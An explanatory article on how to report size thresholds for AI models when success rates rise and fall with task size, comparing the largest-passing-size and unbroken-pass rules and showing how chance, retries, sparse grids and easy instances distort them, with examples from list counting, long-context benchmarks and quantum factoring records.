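# Capability thresholds on non-monotone success curves: the largest passing size or the largest size with every smaller size passing

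## What is a size threshold, and why does a success curve not always fall?

A size threshold is a measure of how large a task an AI model can handle. To find it, evaluators give the model one kind of task at increasing sizes, record how often it succeeds at each size, and report the largest size that still meets some standard. Size can mean the length of a text, the number of objects in a picture or the number of steps in a procedure. If success falls steadily as the task grows, the success rate drops below the standard only once, so there is only one possible threshold. But some success rates fall below the standard, rise above it and fall below it again, so the threshold depends on which crossing the evaluator uses.

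Counting the items in a list is about as simple an example as one can find. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, showed language models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. One of the models was Qwen 2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On lists of common English words, 20 at each length, it did as follows:

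| Items in the list | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 20 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| At a bar of 0.80 (16 out of 20) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The *size* is the quantity that grows from column to column, in this case the number of items. The *grid* is the set of sizes that the evaluator tests, and a *trial* is one attempt by the model at one list. The *success curve* is the success rate as a function of size. Finding a threshold from the curve also requires a *bar*, the success rate that a size must reach to pass. Ait Hou and colleagues set no bar; the bottom row applies one of 0.80 for illustration.

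The sequence of passes and failures in that row is the *pass pattern*. A *gap* is a failed size with a passed size above it, so 9, 11, 12 and 13 are gaps and 15 is not. For this model, an evaluator will report 14 if they want the largest size that passes, or 8 if they want the largest size with no failure at or below it.

People want one number so they can rank models, follow progress from year to year, or decide how long a document they can safely hand over. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting in models that take pictures as input, gives each model a single "counting range" and puts a "≥" in front of it if the model still passed at the largest number of objects tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a range of 150 objects when it answers straight away and 80 when it first counts in words. Single numbers like these are compact and easy to compare, but a reader who sees only "14" for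 Qwen can't tell that the model got 1 list in 20 right at 11 items, and a reader who sees only "8" can't tell that it got every list right at 10.

A single score for each size also hides a good deal of variation among tasks of that size. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, scored four models on 6,550 questions about long texts. At equal length, scores were lower when the answer drew on more of the text, when the relevant passages were further apart, and when the answer took more dependent steps. Doubling the number of dependent steps was associated with about the same drop in score as doubling the length of the text.

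### How far chance alone moves the curve

The *true curve* is what unlimited trials would show. The *observed curve* is what the evaluator measured, and the two differ by luck. If the model's true success rate at some size is p, each trial is a draw that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of one such draw is p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the binomial standard error:

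standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.8 the standard error is 0.4/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. It is 0.13 with nine trials, 0.067 with 36, and 0.018 with 500. About 95% of observed rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a model with a true success rate of 80% can easily score anywhere from 67% to 93% on 36 trials.

A curve is *non-monotone* if it rises at some larger size after falling. An observed curve can easily do this even when the true curve only falls. Suppose the true success rate is 0.85 at one size and 0.80 at the next. The larger size will score higher about 27% of the time with nine trials at each size, about 24% with 36, and about 2% with 500. Where the true curve is flat, more trials make these spurious rises smaller but no less common. Five sizes with the same true rate will produce observed rates in falling order only about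 once in 120 attempts, because five numbers have 120 possible orders.

Real benchmarks are at the small end of this range. Fiction.liveBench tests how well models follow a story as the text gets longer. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, each cut to several lengths. The news site The Decoder described OpenAI's o3 as flawless on this benchmark up to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and fluctuating at 16,000 and 60,000. It described a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as rebounding from a minor dip at 8,000. One question out of 36 is worth 2.8 percentage points, so a minor dip may reflect only one or two answers. The same questions recur at every length, which makes comparisons between lengths somewhat steadier than the formula suggests, but a dip that small still means little. Perfect scores are also uncertain, since a model with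 a true success rate of 0.92 answers all 36 questions correctly about one time in twenty.

### Dips with other causes

A dip in a success curve is often due to chance, but several other causes produce a rise and fall that remains however many trials are run.

The questions may differ from size to size. *LongBench v2*, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, groups its questions by text length into short (up to 32,000 words), medium (up to 128,000) and long (up to 2 million). Its leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.2% on short, 56.3% on medium and 71.0% on long, so with a bar of 60% the model would pass short and long but fail medium. If the questions split evenly over the three ranges, the difference between two ranges would have a standard error of about 5 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 15 points, even allowing that it is the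 steepest among three dozen models. A better explanation, from a note under the table, is that the mix of tasks differs considerably between the ranges. The human scores also suggest this, since people with 15 minutes per question did worst on the short texts (47.2%) and best on the medium ones (59.1%). But the mix does not affect every model's curve in the same way, because Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 68.3% to 60.0% to 55.7% on the same questions.

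The task itself also often gets more complicated as the input grows. For example, a route-finding puzzle needs a bigger network to fill a longer text. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to avoid this by holding the task fixed and varying only the amount of text around it. Performance still declined unevenly with length across the 18 models they tested.

Some sizes may contain easier or more familiar instances. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports 30 counting trials at every length from 1 to 100 and finds GPT-4 much more accurate when the right answer is a number people write often, such as 100, than when it is a rarer one, such as 83. A number's frequency predicted accuracy better than its size did. Memorized solutions could also raise accuracy at particular sizes. In the N-queens puzzle, the player places N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another,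 and the 8-by-8 version is the classic one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested seven models on boards from 4-by-4 to 12-by-12. Across such a range, a model that had seen many 8-by-8 solutions in training could do better at 8 than at 7 or 9 without being better at the puzzle in general.

A model can also be right by coincidence. When OLMo 2-32B, another model in the list-counting experiment, miscounted, it often gave the same few numbers, mainly 11 and 14. On lists that mixed several languages, it scored 0.00 at 13 items, 0.80 at 14 and 0.10 at 15. With a pass mark of 0.80, it passes only at 14, probably because it tends to answer 14 anyway.

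A model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can make the success curve rise and fall at regular intervals. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes, with any one or two left over in a shorter group, and most of GPT-5's mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers. Testing only at 30, 60 and 90 digits would miss this pattern, while testing only at 30, 40, 50 and 60 would make it look like an irregular dip.

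Sometimes a larger problem is not harder. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on a set of variables. With few conditions, almost any choice works. With very many, the conditions contradict each other and the contradiction is easy to find. The hard puzzles lie in between, at around 4.3 conditions per variable. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) drew about 5,000 random puzzles and found that all the models they tested did well at both ends and worse in the middle, where most fell to about 10% accuracy. DeepSeek R1 did far better than the rest, but its accuracy also dipped. A threshold in number of conditions would make little sense for this task, whichever rule the evaluator used.

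### A dip that is really there

Qwen's collapse at 11 items is the clearest documented case of a real dip. The model got 20 lists out of 20 right at 10 items, 1 out of 20 at 11, and 15 out of 20 at 12. If its true rate at 11 were also 0.75, a result that bad would turn up less than once in ten billion runs. The mistakes follow a pattern too: faced with 11 items, the model almost always answers 12. (Some of its successes at 12 may owe something to the same habit.)

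Ait Hou and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. Three rewordings of the question did not remove the difference between even and odd lengths. With rare English words, the model scored 0.30 at 11 and 0.95 at 12. With random strings of letters and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item, the dip was shallower, at 0.55 against 1.00, so a heavier load of tokens is not the cause. Asking the model to number the items before answering removed the dip, and accuracy was at least 0.98 at both even and odd lengths. When the model's answer was wrong, the researchers could usually still read the correct count from its internal activity, so the fault seems to lie in producing the answer rather than in counting.

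Accuracy can also fall and then recover as text gets longer. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, had models judge factual claims with the evidence buried in filler text of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The claims were the same at every length, so a change of questions can't explain the dip. On the 4,000 claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, the larger model did worst at 4,000 tokens wherever the evidence was placed. At one position it scored 0.71 at that length and 0.82 at 16,000 tokens, with a standard error under 0.01. Nobody has established the cause, and because all the filler came from a single Wikipedia article about llamas, the dip could be due to that filler as much as to the length.

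### Running the size again

Running new trials at the same size can separate a chance dip from a real one. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 9 trials at one size, which is below the bar, but passes at the sizes on either side. If its true success rate at that size is 0.9, it would score that low about 5% of the time. A hundred new trials would then give a rate near 0.90, give or take 0.06, and the dip would disappear. If the true rate is 0.5, the new trials would give a rate near 0.50 and the dip would remain. The new trials have to be counted without the original nine, because the evaluator chose this size for its low score, so the original trials tend to understate the true rate.

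The new trials also have to use new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in an evaluation into prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the old questions reduces only the prediction noise. This matters a lot for Qwen because Ait Hou and colleagues ran it with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so should give the same answer to the same list every time. A rerun on the original 20 lists would reproduce any dip, even one due to chance. They did run 40 new lists at 13 items, and the success rate was 0.05, compared with 0.25 on the first 20. Estimates from 20 trials do move like this, but 13 items remained a clear failure.

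Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, saw the other outcome when they rescanned ten models five times each on a different counting task. Failures at individual lengths recurred no more often than chance would predict, although the length at which counting permanently broke down stayed fairly stable. A program can generate hundreds of new trials for tasks like these. Nearly a hundred people wrote the LongBench v2 questions, so repeating the test on its medium range would mean commissioning new ones. These would need the same mix of tasks, because a different mix could change the result for reasons unrelated to chance.

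## What do the two rules say, and when do they disagree?

Two rules can turn the pattern of passing sizes into one number. The *largest-pass threshold* is the largest tested size that passes, even if some smaller sizes fail. The *unbroken-pass threshold* is the largest tested size that passes along with every smaller tested size. For the Qwen model that counted lists, at a bar of 0.80, the largest-pass threshold was 14 and the unbroken-pass threshold was 8.

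In symbols, let the grid be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₘ and let b be the bar. At size sᵢ the model succeeds in kᵢ of nᵢ trials. The pass indicator xᵢ is 1 if kᵢ/nᵢ ≥ b, and 0 otherwise. The largest-pass threshold L and the unbroken-pass threshold U are then:

L = max { sᵢ : xᵢ = 1 }

U = max { sᵢ : x₁ = x₂ = … = xᵢ = 1 }

U never exceeds L, because any size that qualifies for U must pass, and L is the largest size that passes. The two are equal exactly when the pattern has no gap, meaning no failed size with a passing size above it. Without a gap, every size below L passes, so L also qualifies for U. With a gap, U lies below the failed size and L lies above it.

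Very few of the possible pass/fail patterns have no gap. A pattern without a gap is a run of passes followed by a run of failures, so the number of passes determines it. A grid of m sizes therefore has only m + 1 such patterns out of 2ᵐ, or 13 out of 4,096 for 12 sizes. An evaluator who accurately measures a falling curve at 12 sizes always gets one of those 13, and so can easily write a definition without noticing that it could mean either rule.

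### A record of twelve sizes

Suppose a model attempts tasks of sizes 1 to 12, five times each, and the bar is 60%, or three successes out of five.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| At a bar of 60% | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |

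Sizes 1 to 5 all pass and size 6 fails, so the unbroken-pass threshold is 5. The largest-pass threshold is 11, the largest size that passes. Sizes 6, 9 and 10 are gaps because they fail while a larger size passes. Size 12 also fails, but it isn't a gap because no larger size passes. The success rate drops to four out of five at size 4 and recovers at size 5, but four out of five is still above the bar, so the drop affects neither threshold. A curve fitted to all 60 trials would give a third threshold.

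How far the two rules disagree depends on the bar. The same 60 trials give these thresholds:

| Bar | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken-pass threshold | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest-pass threshold | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

Raising the bar can only turn passes into failures, so it never increases either threshold. But the gap between the two thresholds can widen or narrow, from 2 at the lowest bar to 6 in the middle and back to 2 at the highest, where a single miss at size 4 separates them.

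### What a reader can conclude from each number

A largest-pass threshold of 11 means that the model passes at one or more tested sizes of at least 11, which is an existential claim. An unbroken-pass threshold of 5 means that it passes at every tested size up to 5, which is a universal claim.

Either threshold alone leaves many possible patterns of passes and failures. If the largest-pass threshold is 11, size 11 passed and size 12 failed, but the other ten sizes could each have passed or failed, which leaves 1,024 possible patterns. If the unbroken-pass threshold is 5, sizes 1 to 5 passed and size 6 failed, which leaves 64. Knowing both thresholds leaves 16.

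Confusing the two claims can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the model. Suppose an operator takes 11 as the limit and sends the model tasks of sizes 1 to 11 equally often. At the rates in the table, the model would succeed 69% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time at sizes 9 and 10. With 5 as the limit, it would succeed 96% of the time. But anyone who takes 5 to mean that the model can't do larger tasks is wrong about sizes 7 and 8, where it succeeded in eight trials out of ten. That error matters when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something at all.

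Both claims cover only the sizes on the grid. Suppose the evaluator had tested only sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, doubling each time, as people often do with context lengths. All four would pass, both thresholds would be 8, and the evaluator would miss the failure at size 6. With only the odd sizes the thresholds would be 7 and 11, and with only the even sizes 4 and 8. If the results at the old sizes stand, adding new sizes can move the first failure down and the last pass up, but never the reverse, so a finer grid can reveal a gap but can't remove one.

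More trials can remove a gap between the two thresholds if the gap was due to chance. As trials accumulate, whether each size passes becomes clear, and both thresholds settle. They settle on the same size if the true curve only falls. But if it drops below the bar and then rises above it again, they settle on different sizes because they measure two different properties of the model, and further trials only make the evaluator more certain of both.

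The fact-checking experiment of Bernardelle and colleagues comes close to this situation. With the evidence at one position, the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy dipped at 4,000 tokens and had recovered at 16,000. At a bar of 0.75, which lies between its scores at those two lengths, its largest-pass threshold would be 16,000 tokens and its unbroken-pass threshold at most 2,000. Both scores are about five standard errors or more from that bar, so testing more claims of the same kind would be very unlikely to make the two thresholds agree. Yet averaged over all positions of the evidence, this model's accuracy varied less with length than any other model's in the study. A shallow dip can separate the thresholds by a factor of eight if it crosses the bar.

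### Wordings in use

Published definitions often fit both rules. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a guide to running and evaluating language models, defines effective context as the longest tested length at which the score "remains" at or above the bar. This could equally mean the longest length that passes (the largest-pass threshold) or the longest length that passes along with every shorter tested length (the unbroken-pass threshold). RULER, a long-context benchmark, likewise reports a longest passing length.

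The ambiguity doesn't affect the result in the guide's own example. Verma gave three Qwen3 models a task in which they had to follow a variable through six steps in a long text, with 30 trials at each length. Qwen3-8B got all 30 right at about 2,000 tokens, 9 at 16,000 and 10 at 28,000. The guide omits its result at 8,000. At the example bar of 85%, the model fails at both of the longer lengths, so either reading gives 2,000 tokens. But the rise from 9 to 10 correct answers would be enough to make the readings disagree if the bar were one third. The model would then fail at 16,000 and pass at 28,000, so the largest passing length would be 28,000, and the largest with every shorter length passing would be 2,000. Nobody is likely to pick that bar, and a difference of one answer is well within chance.

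Verma also advises against reporting a single length when the grid is sparse. If a model passes at 8,000 tokens and fails at 16,000, the crossing is somewhere between the two, and reporting 10,000 or 12,000 would require more measurements or a justified interpolation. Verma therefore recommends reporting the last pass and the first fail as a bracket, which for Qwen3-8B is 2,000 and 16,000. This is good advice when the passes have no gaps, but in the twelve-size record the last pass is 11 and the first fail is 6, so the two don't form a bracket. The model goes from passing to failing three times in that record, between 5 and 6, between 8 and 9, and between 11 and 12. The unbroken-pass rule uses the first of these drops, and the largest-pass rule uses the last.

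Elsewhere in the guide, a test was thrown out because its success rate rose with size. The test, an early version of a retrieval task, hid several target facts in a long text, and the model recalled them better when there were eight than when there were four. More targets should not make the task easier, so Verma inspected the generator and found that the eight-target texts had more of their targets near the end. A corrected test with fixed positions replaced the original. Discarding a test seems right when the rise comes from a fault in the test, but discarding every rising curve would be a mistake, since some of the dips in fact-checking and list counting appeared on well-matched questions.

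*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures how reliably models make the right replacements as the number of rules and other demands grow. To make models comparable, it defines capacity along one kind of load while holding the others at their smallest values. It and similar work refer to "the load" at which success falls to a given level, but there is a single such load only if the success probability falls to that level once. The twelve-size record would give three candidates.

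Yang and Wang (2026) define the threshold explicitly in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. Some of the problems were impossible because the stated load would collapse the beam or the stated speed would burst the disk, and a model should reject these. The researchers call the excess over the physical limit the margin, and they tested margins from 0.01% to 30%. They expressed each model's threshold as a bracket. Its upper end is the smallest margin at which the model rejects at least half of the impossible problems, provided that it also does so at every larger margin tested. Its lower end is the next smaller margin tested.

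Larger margins should be easier here, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from context length. Otherwise, this is the unbroken-pass rule with a bar of one half, which requires a model to pass at every easier tested margin. It can pass at a margin without getting every problem right. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed 9 of the 52 impossible beams at margins of 0.1% and above, but its beam threshold is still between 0.03% and 0.1% because it rejected at least half of the beams at each of those margins.

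For two models, the published counts imply a gap in the disk results. The test had five impossible disks at each of the margins 0.3% and 1%, and four at each of 3% and 6%. Anthropic's Opus 5 has a published threshold between 3% and 6%, which means it passed at 6% and failed at 3%. But it also rejected five of the ten disks at the two smallest margins, where a pass takes at least three rejections out of five. However the five rejections are split, exactly one of these margins has three or more, so the model passed at either 0.3% or 1% but not both. If the threshold were the smallest margin that passes, it would be 0.3% or 1% instead of 6%.

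OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna is a more extreme case. Its threshold is "not reached" because it rejected fewer than half of the disks at 6%, the easiest margin. It rejected four of the eight disks at 3% and 6% combined, so at least three of those rejections came at 3%. It also rejected six of the ten disks at the small margins. It therefore has no threshold on the grid if every easier margin must also pass, but a threshold of 1% or lower if the hardest passing margin counts on its own.

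Neither gap is strong evidence of a real dip. A model with a 50% chance of rejecting each such disk would reject at most one out of four about 31% of the time. When Yang and Wang repeated the test, Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18 impossible disks. GPT-6-Luna also rejected 3 of the 18 possible disks, so some of its correct rejections may have been luck.

### First failures and searches

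Some researchers report the first size that fails instead of the last that passes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many steps. The paper defines a model's horizon length as the first step at which its task accuracy drops below the bar. On the twelve-size record, this definition gives 6, one size above the unbroken-pass threshold. For an example with a smooth curve, suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake. It completes t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, which is 0.505 at 68 steps and just under 0.500 at 69. At a bar of 0.5, the horizon length is 69, while both thresholds are 68.

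Task accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues score it, also rules out gaps. A run counts as a success at a given step only if it has contained no mistake up to that point. A run that goes wrong at step 6 is still a failure at step 7, so the success rate over a fixed set of runs can never rise, and the two rules always agree. Sinha and colleagues also report turn accuracy, which counts whether each update is right regardless of earlier mistakes. It can rise after falling, so the two rules can disagree.

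Confusion can also arise when a paper defines a threshold by one rule but uses a search that may not find it. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) studied how many of the tokens in a text a language model uses. At each point in the model's processing, they kept only the N tokens it gave the most weight and measured how much worse its predictions became. They define the effective set size as the smallest N that keeps the loss of accuracy within a tolerance such as 5%. Keeping more tokens should make prediction easier, so the smallest passing N is the counterpart of the largest-pass threshold. To find it, they tested powers of two and then searched between them for the whole number where the model began to pass, without trying every smaller N. If some untested smaller N also passed, the true minimum would be lower than their result.

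Binary search can even produce a number that neither rule gives. In the twelve-size record, suppose the search starts from the pass at size 1 and the failure at size 12, which have a midpoint of 6.5. An evaluator who rounds down tests size 6, which fails, then 3, 4 and 5, which pass, and stops at 5. An evaluator who rounds up tests size 7, which passes, then 10 and 9, which fail, then 8, which passes, and stops at 8. Each has tested only six sizes, and neither has found a gap or the pass at size 11. This search saves trials, but it depends on the curve having a single crossing and can easily miss evidence of others.

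### Edge cases

If the smallest size, s₁, fails, no size qualifies for the unbroken-pass threshold. The evaluator should report that threshold as "below s₁", with the actual size filled in, rather than zero, because nobody tested size zero. The largest-pass threshold may still exist, since a larger size may pass. If every size fails, both thresholds are below s₁.

Epoch AI handles a similar case differently when it estimates the input length at which a model's accuracy is 80%. It discards models whose estimate is below 50 tokens, on the grounds that they can't do the task even on short inputs. But a reader can't easily tell a discarded model from an untested one, so "below" is the better entry.

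When a model fails at the easy end, the evaluator should also check whether it answered at all. In the mechanical-limits experiment, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected fewer than half of the impossible beams at 30%, the easiest margin. Across all margins, it failed to reject 17 impossible beams. It accepted two of them, and the other 15 calls ended without an answer, ten at the time limit and five after software errors. Yang and Wang count unanswered calls as misses, which is reasonable as long as the evaluator does so at every size and reports the number.

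If every tested size passes, both thresholds equal the largest one, sₘ, and should be reported as "at least sₘ". Verma writes "at least 28k" for the two larger Qwen3 models, which got every trial right. If the largest size passes but a smaller one fails, the largest-pass threshold is still "at least sₘ", but the unbroken-pass threshold is a specific smaller size, reported without "at least".

Epoch AI instead extends a fitted line beyond the tested range. This gives about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over two benchmarks, one of which tests only up to 192,000 tokens. Epoch AI warns that such extrapolations are less reliable, and reporting a threshold as "at least" a given size avoids them.

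A score equal to the bar passes, because the definition of xᵢ uses ≥. Such ties are common with few trials. In the twelve-size record, size 11 passes with exactly 60%. If a size had to exceed the bar, the largest-pass threshold would fall from 11 to 8 and the unbroken-pass threshold would stay at 5. The Qwen model that counted lists tied the bar at 7 items, with 16 out of 20. The stricter rule would lower its unbroken-pass threshold from 8 to 6 and leave its largest-pass threshold at 14.

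A published threshold can depend on the same choice. In Yang and Wang, Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, has a beam threshold between 1% and 3% because it made exactly two rejections out of four at each margin from 3% upward. If the bar had been "more than half", its threshold would have been "not reached". An evaluator can avoid ties by choosing a bar that no whole number of successes can hit. With 30 trials and a bar of 85%, the model would need 25.5 successes, so 25 fails and 26 passes. Avoiding ties doesn't help when a model's true success rate is exactly at the bar. With a bar of 60%, such a model passes about 68% of the time in five trials and about half the time in many trials, so running more trials doesn't settle the result at that size.

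A size without results counts as neither a pass nor a failure. When Verma first tried to run Qwen3-32B with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the software could not reserve enough memory. Recording a failure at 32,000 would have been wrong, because the problem was the hardware settings and not the model's ability. Qwen3-8B has no result at 8,000 tokens, so both of its thresholds at the 85% bar stay at 2,000. A pass there would raise both to 8,000. The evaluator should therefore report the next tested size along with the threshold, as in "2,000, with the next test at 16,000".

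The next tested size above the unbroken-pass threshold always fails, so the true curve probably crosses the bar between those two sizes, possibly more than once. Between two sizes that both pass, the curve may stay above the bar or drop below it and recover, and distinguishing these cases requires testing a size in between.

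## How much can a lucky success raise the largest passing size?

A *false pass* is a size that passes by chance although its true success rate is below the bar. The largest-pass threshold is the largest tested size that passes, whatever happens at smaller sizes, so it is very sensitive to false passes. The *true limit* is the largest size whose true rate reaches the bar. One false pass above the true limit makes the reported threshold too high, and every tested size above that limit is another chance for one.

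Suppose the model has a true success rate of pᵢ at size sᵢ, makes nᵢ trials there, and needs cᵢ successes to pass. (With a bar of b, cᵢ is the smallest whole number that is at least b × nᵢ.) The chance of passing is then the binomial probability of cᵢ or more successes:

qᵢ = sum over k from cᵢ to nᵢ of C(nᵢ, k) × pᵢᵏ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿⁱ⁻ᵏ

Here C(nᵢ, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nᵢ trials succeed. The size fails with probability 1 − qᵢ. If the trials at different sizes are independent, all the sizes above the limit fail with a probability equal to the product of these terms, so:

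chance of at least one false pass = 1 − ∏ (1 − qᵢ)

Take a bar of one half and ten sizes above the limit, each with a true success rate of 0.2. With five trials per size, a pass needs three successes, which happens 5.8% of the time. All ten sizes fail with probability 0.942¹⁰ = 0.55, which leaves a 45% chance that the threshold is too high. Other numbers of trials give:

| Trials per size | Successes needed | Chance that one given size passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes | Average overshoot, in sizes |
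|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 89% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 45% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 28% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.26% | 3% | 0.1 |

The last column averages over all runs, including those with no false pass. With ten trials per size, most runs have no overshoot, but the average overshoot among the rest is 5.8 sizes. An overshoot can reach the top of the grid, because the largest size is as likely to pass by luck as the size just above the limit. If each size is double the one before, an overshoot of six sizes overstates the limit by a factor of 64.

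Running more trials per size doesn't always make a false pass less likely. With two trials, one success is enough to meet the bar exactly, so a size passes 36% of the time and the chance of at least one false pass rises to 99%. That chance is also higher with six trials (65%) than with five (45%), because three successes in six again meet the bar exactly. An odd number of trials can't land exactly on the bar, which avoids the problem.

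A flat rate of 0.2 is a simplification, and the errors differ when the rate falls with size. Suppose the true rates above the limit are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and so on down to zero, with ten trials at each size. The chance of at least one false pass is then 82%, mostly because the rates at the first few sizes are just below the passing threshold. But the overshoot is six sizes or more only about 4% of the time. Long overshoots are common only when the curve has a long tail, meaning the model still succeeds occasionally at sizes far beyond its limit.

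### Longer grids, retries and fewer trials at the top

Adding larger sizes to the grid adds opportunities for a false pass. With ten trials per size and a true rate of 0.2, the chance of at least one false pass is 28% for ten sizes above the limit, 49% for 20 and 74% for 40. An evaluator who tests larger sizes will therefore tend to report a higher threshold for the same model. This doesn't happen if the true rate falls to zero. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing keeps the rate near 0.25, and the chance of at least one false pass across ten sizes, with ten trials each, is then 56%.

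Retrying failed sizes has the same effect. If the evaluator reruns each failed size once and accepts a pass on either run, each size above the limit gets two chances to pass, and the overall chance of a false pass rises from 28% to 49%, as if the grid had twice as many sizes above the limit. A second rerun raises it to 63%. Evaluators don't always think of it as retrying when they repeat a run that "looked wrong", and they rarely repeat a surprising success.

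Retries within a trial are a different matter, because they change the true rate itself. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give the standard formula: a model that solves a question with probability p on one attempt solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.2 this is 0.36 for two attempts, 0.49 for three and 0.59 for four. With four attempts allowed, every size in the example would pass a bar of one half, and more trials would only confirm it. Such a pass isn't false, but it means "solves the task within four attempts", and the evaluator has to say so. (The calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If the model always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing.)

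Large sizes are often expensive to run, but giving them fewer trials makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 trials at each of the five sizes just above the limit and only five at each of the five beyond those. The chance of a false pass is 27%, compared with 3% for 20 trials at every size. Nearly all of that risk comes from the top five sizes, where a false pass raises the largest passing size the most. Spreading the same 125 trials as evenly as possible would lower the chance to about 12%.

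### Easy instances

The binomial formula also assumes that each trial uses a fresh task. Suppose the model always solves one in five tasks of a given size and never solves the others. Ten trials on ten different tasks produce a pass 3.3% of the time, as before, but ten trials on one randomly chosen task produce a pass 20% of the time, because the model passes whenever that task is one it can solve. Over ten sizes, the chance of at least one false pass is then 89%, the same as with a single trial per size. If somebody picks a task because the model finds it easy, the chance is 100%.

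Factoring records show how far a lucky success can raise the largest passing size. Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, and much of today's encryption relies on this being hard. The usual record is the largest number anyone has factored, which is a largest-pass threshold. Quantum computers could in principle use Shor's algorithm to factor large numbers far faster than ordinary computers. To factor N, the algorithm picks a number a. Dividing a, a², a³ and so on by N leaves remainders that repeat in a cycle, and the length of this cycle, called the period, usually leads to the factors. For N = 15 and a = 11, the period is 2, since 11² = 121 leaves a remainder of 1. The numbers on either side of 11 are 10 and 12, which share the factors 5 and 3 with 15.

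Finding the period is the hard part and the reason for using a quantum computer. Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, proved that for every product of two different odd primes there is some *a* with a period of 2. With that *a*, two qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) are enough for a number of any size, and their output is so simple that coin tosses can replace them. They "factored" RSA-768, a 768-bit number, by tossing a penny 20 times. But nobody knows how to find such an *a* for a large number without already knowing the factors. They pointed out that all earlier quantum factoring experiments had benefited from this kind of shortcut to some degree, and proposed judging an experiment by the length of the period it finds instead of the size of the number.

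Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, made a similar point about numbers chosen to be easy. Their main target was a 2024 claim to have factored ten 2,048-bit numbers on a D-Wave machine. The two prime factors of each number were only 2 or 6 apart. If x is halfway between the factors, the number is x² − 1 or x² − 9, so an ordinary square root gives the answer. Gutmann and Neuhaus factored all ten with a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. They ran it on an emulator, and the real machine would need about 16.5 seconds for each number.

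A record can rise without a new experiment. In 2012, a group of physicists in China factored 143 on a quantum device. Two years later, Nikesh Dattani and Nathaniel Bryans argued that the same computation had also factored 3,599, 11,663 and 56,153, according to The Register's *Quantum computing is so powerful it takes two years to understand* (2014). The two factors of each of these four numbers differ in only two binary digits. The reinterpretation raised the record by a factor of almost 400.

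Taken at face value, these claims form a pass pattern with a gap. Gutmann and Neuhaus list successes at 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, a failed attempt at 35 in 2019, and then the far larger numbers. The largest-pass threshold would be a number with over 600 digits, and the unbroken-pass threshold would be 21. The results come from different machines using different methods, so they hardly form a proper success curve, but the failure at 35 is a better guide to the state of the technology than the largest claimed success.

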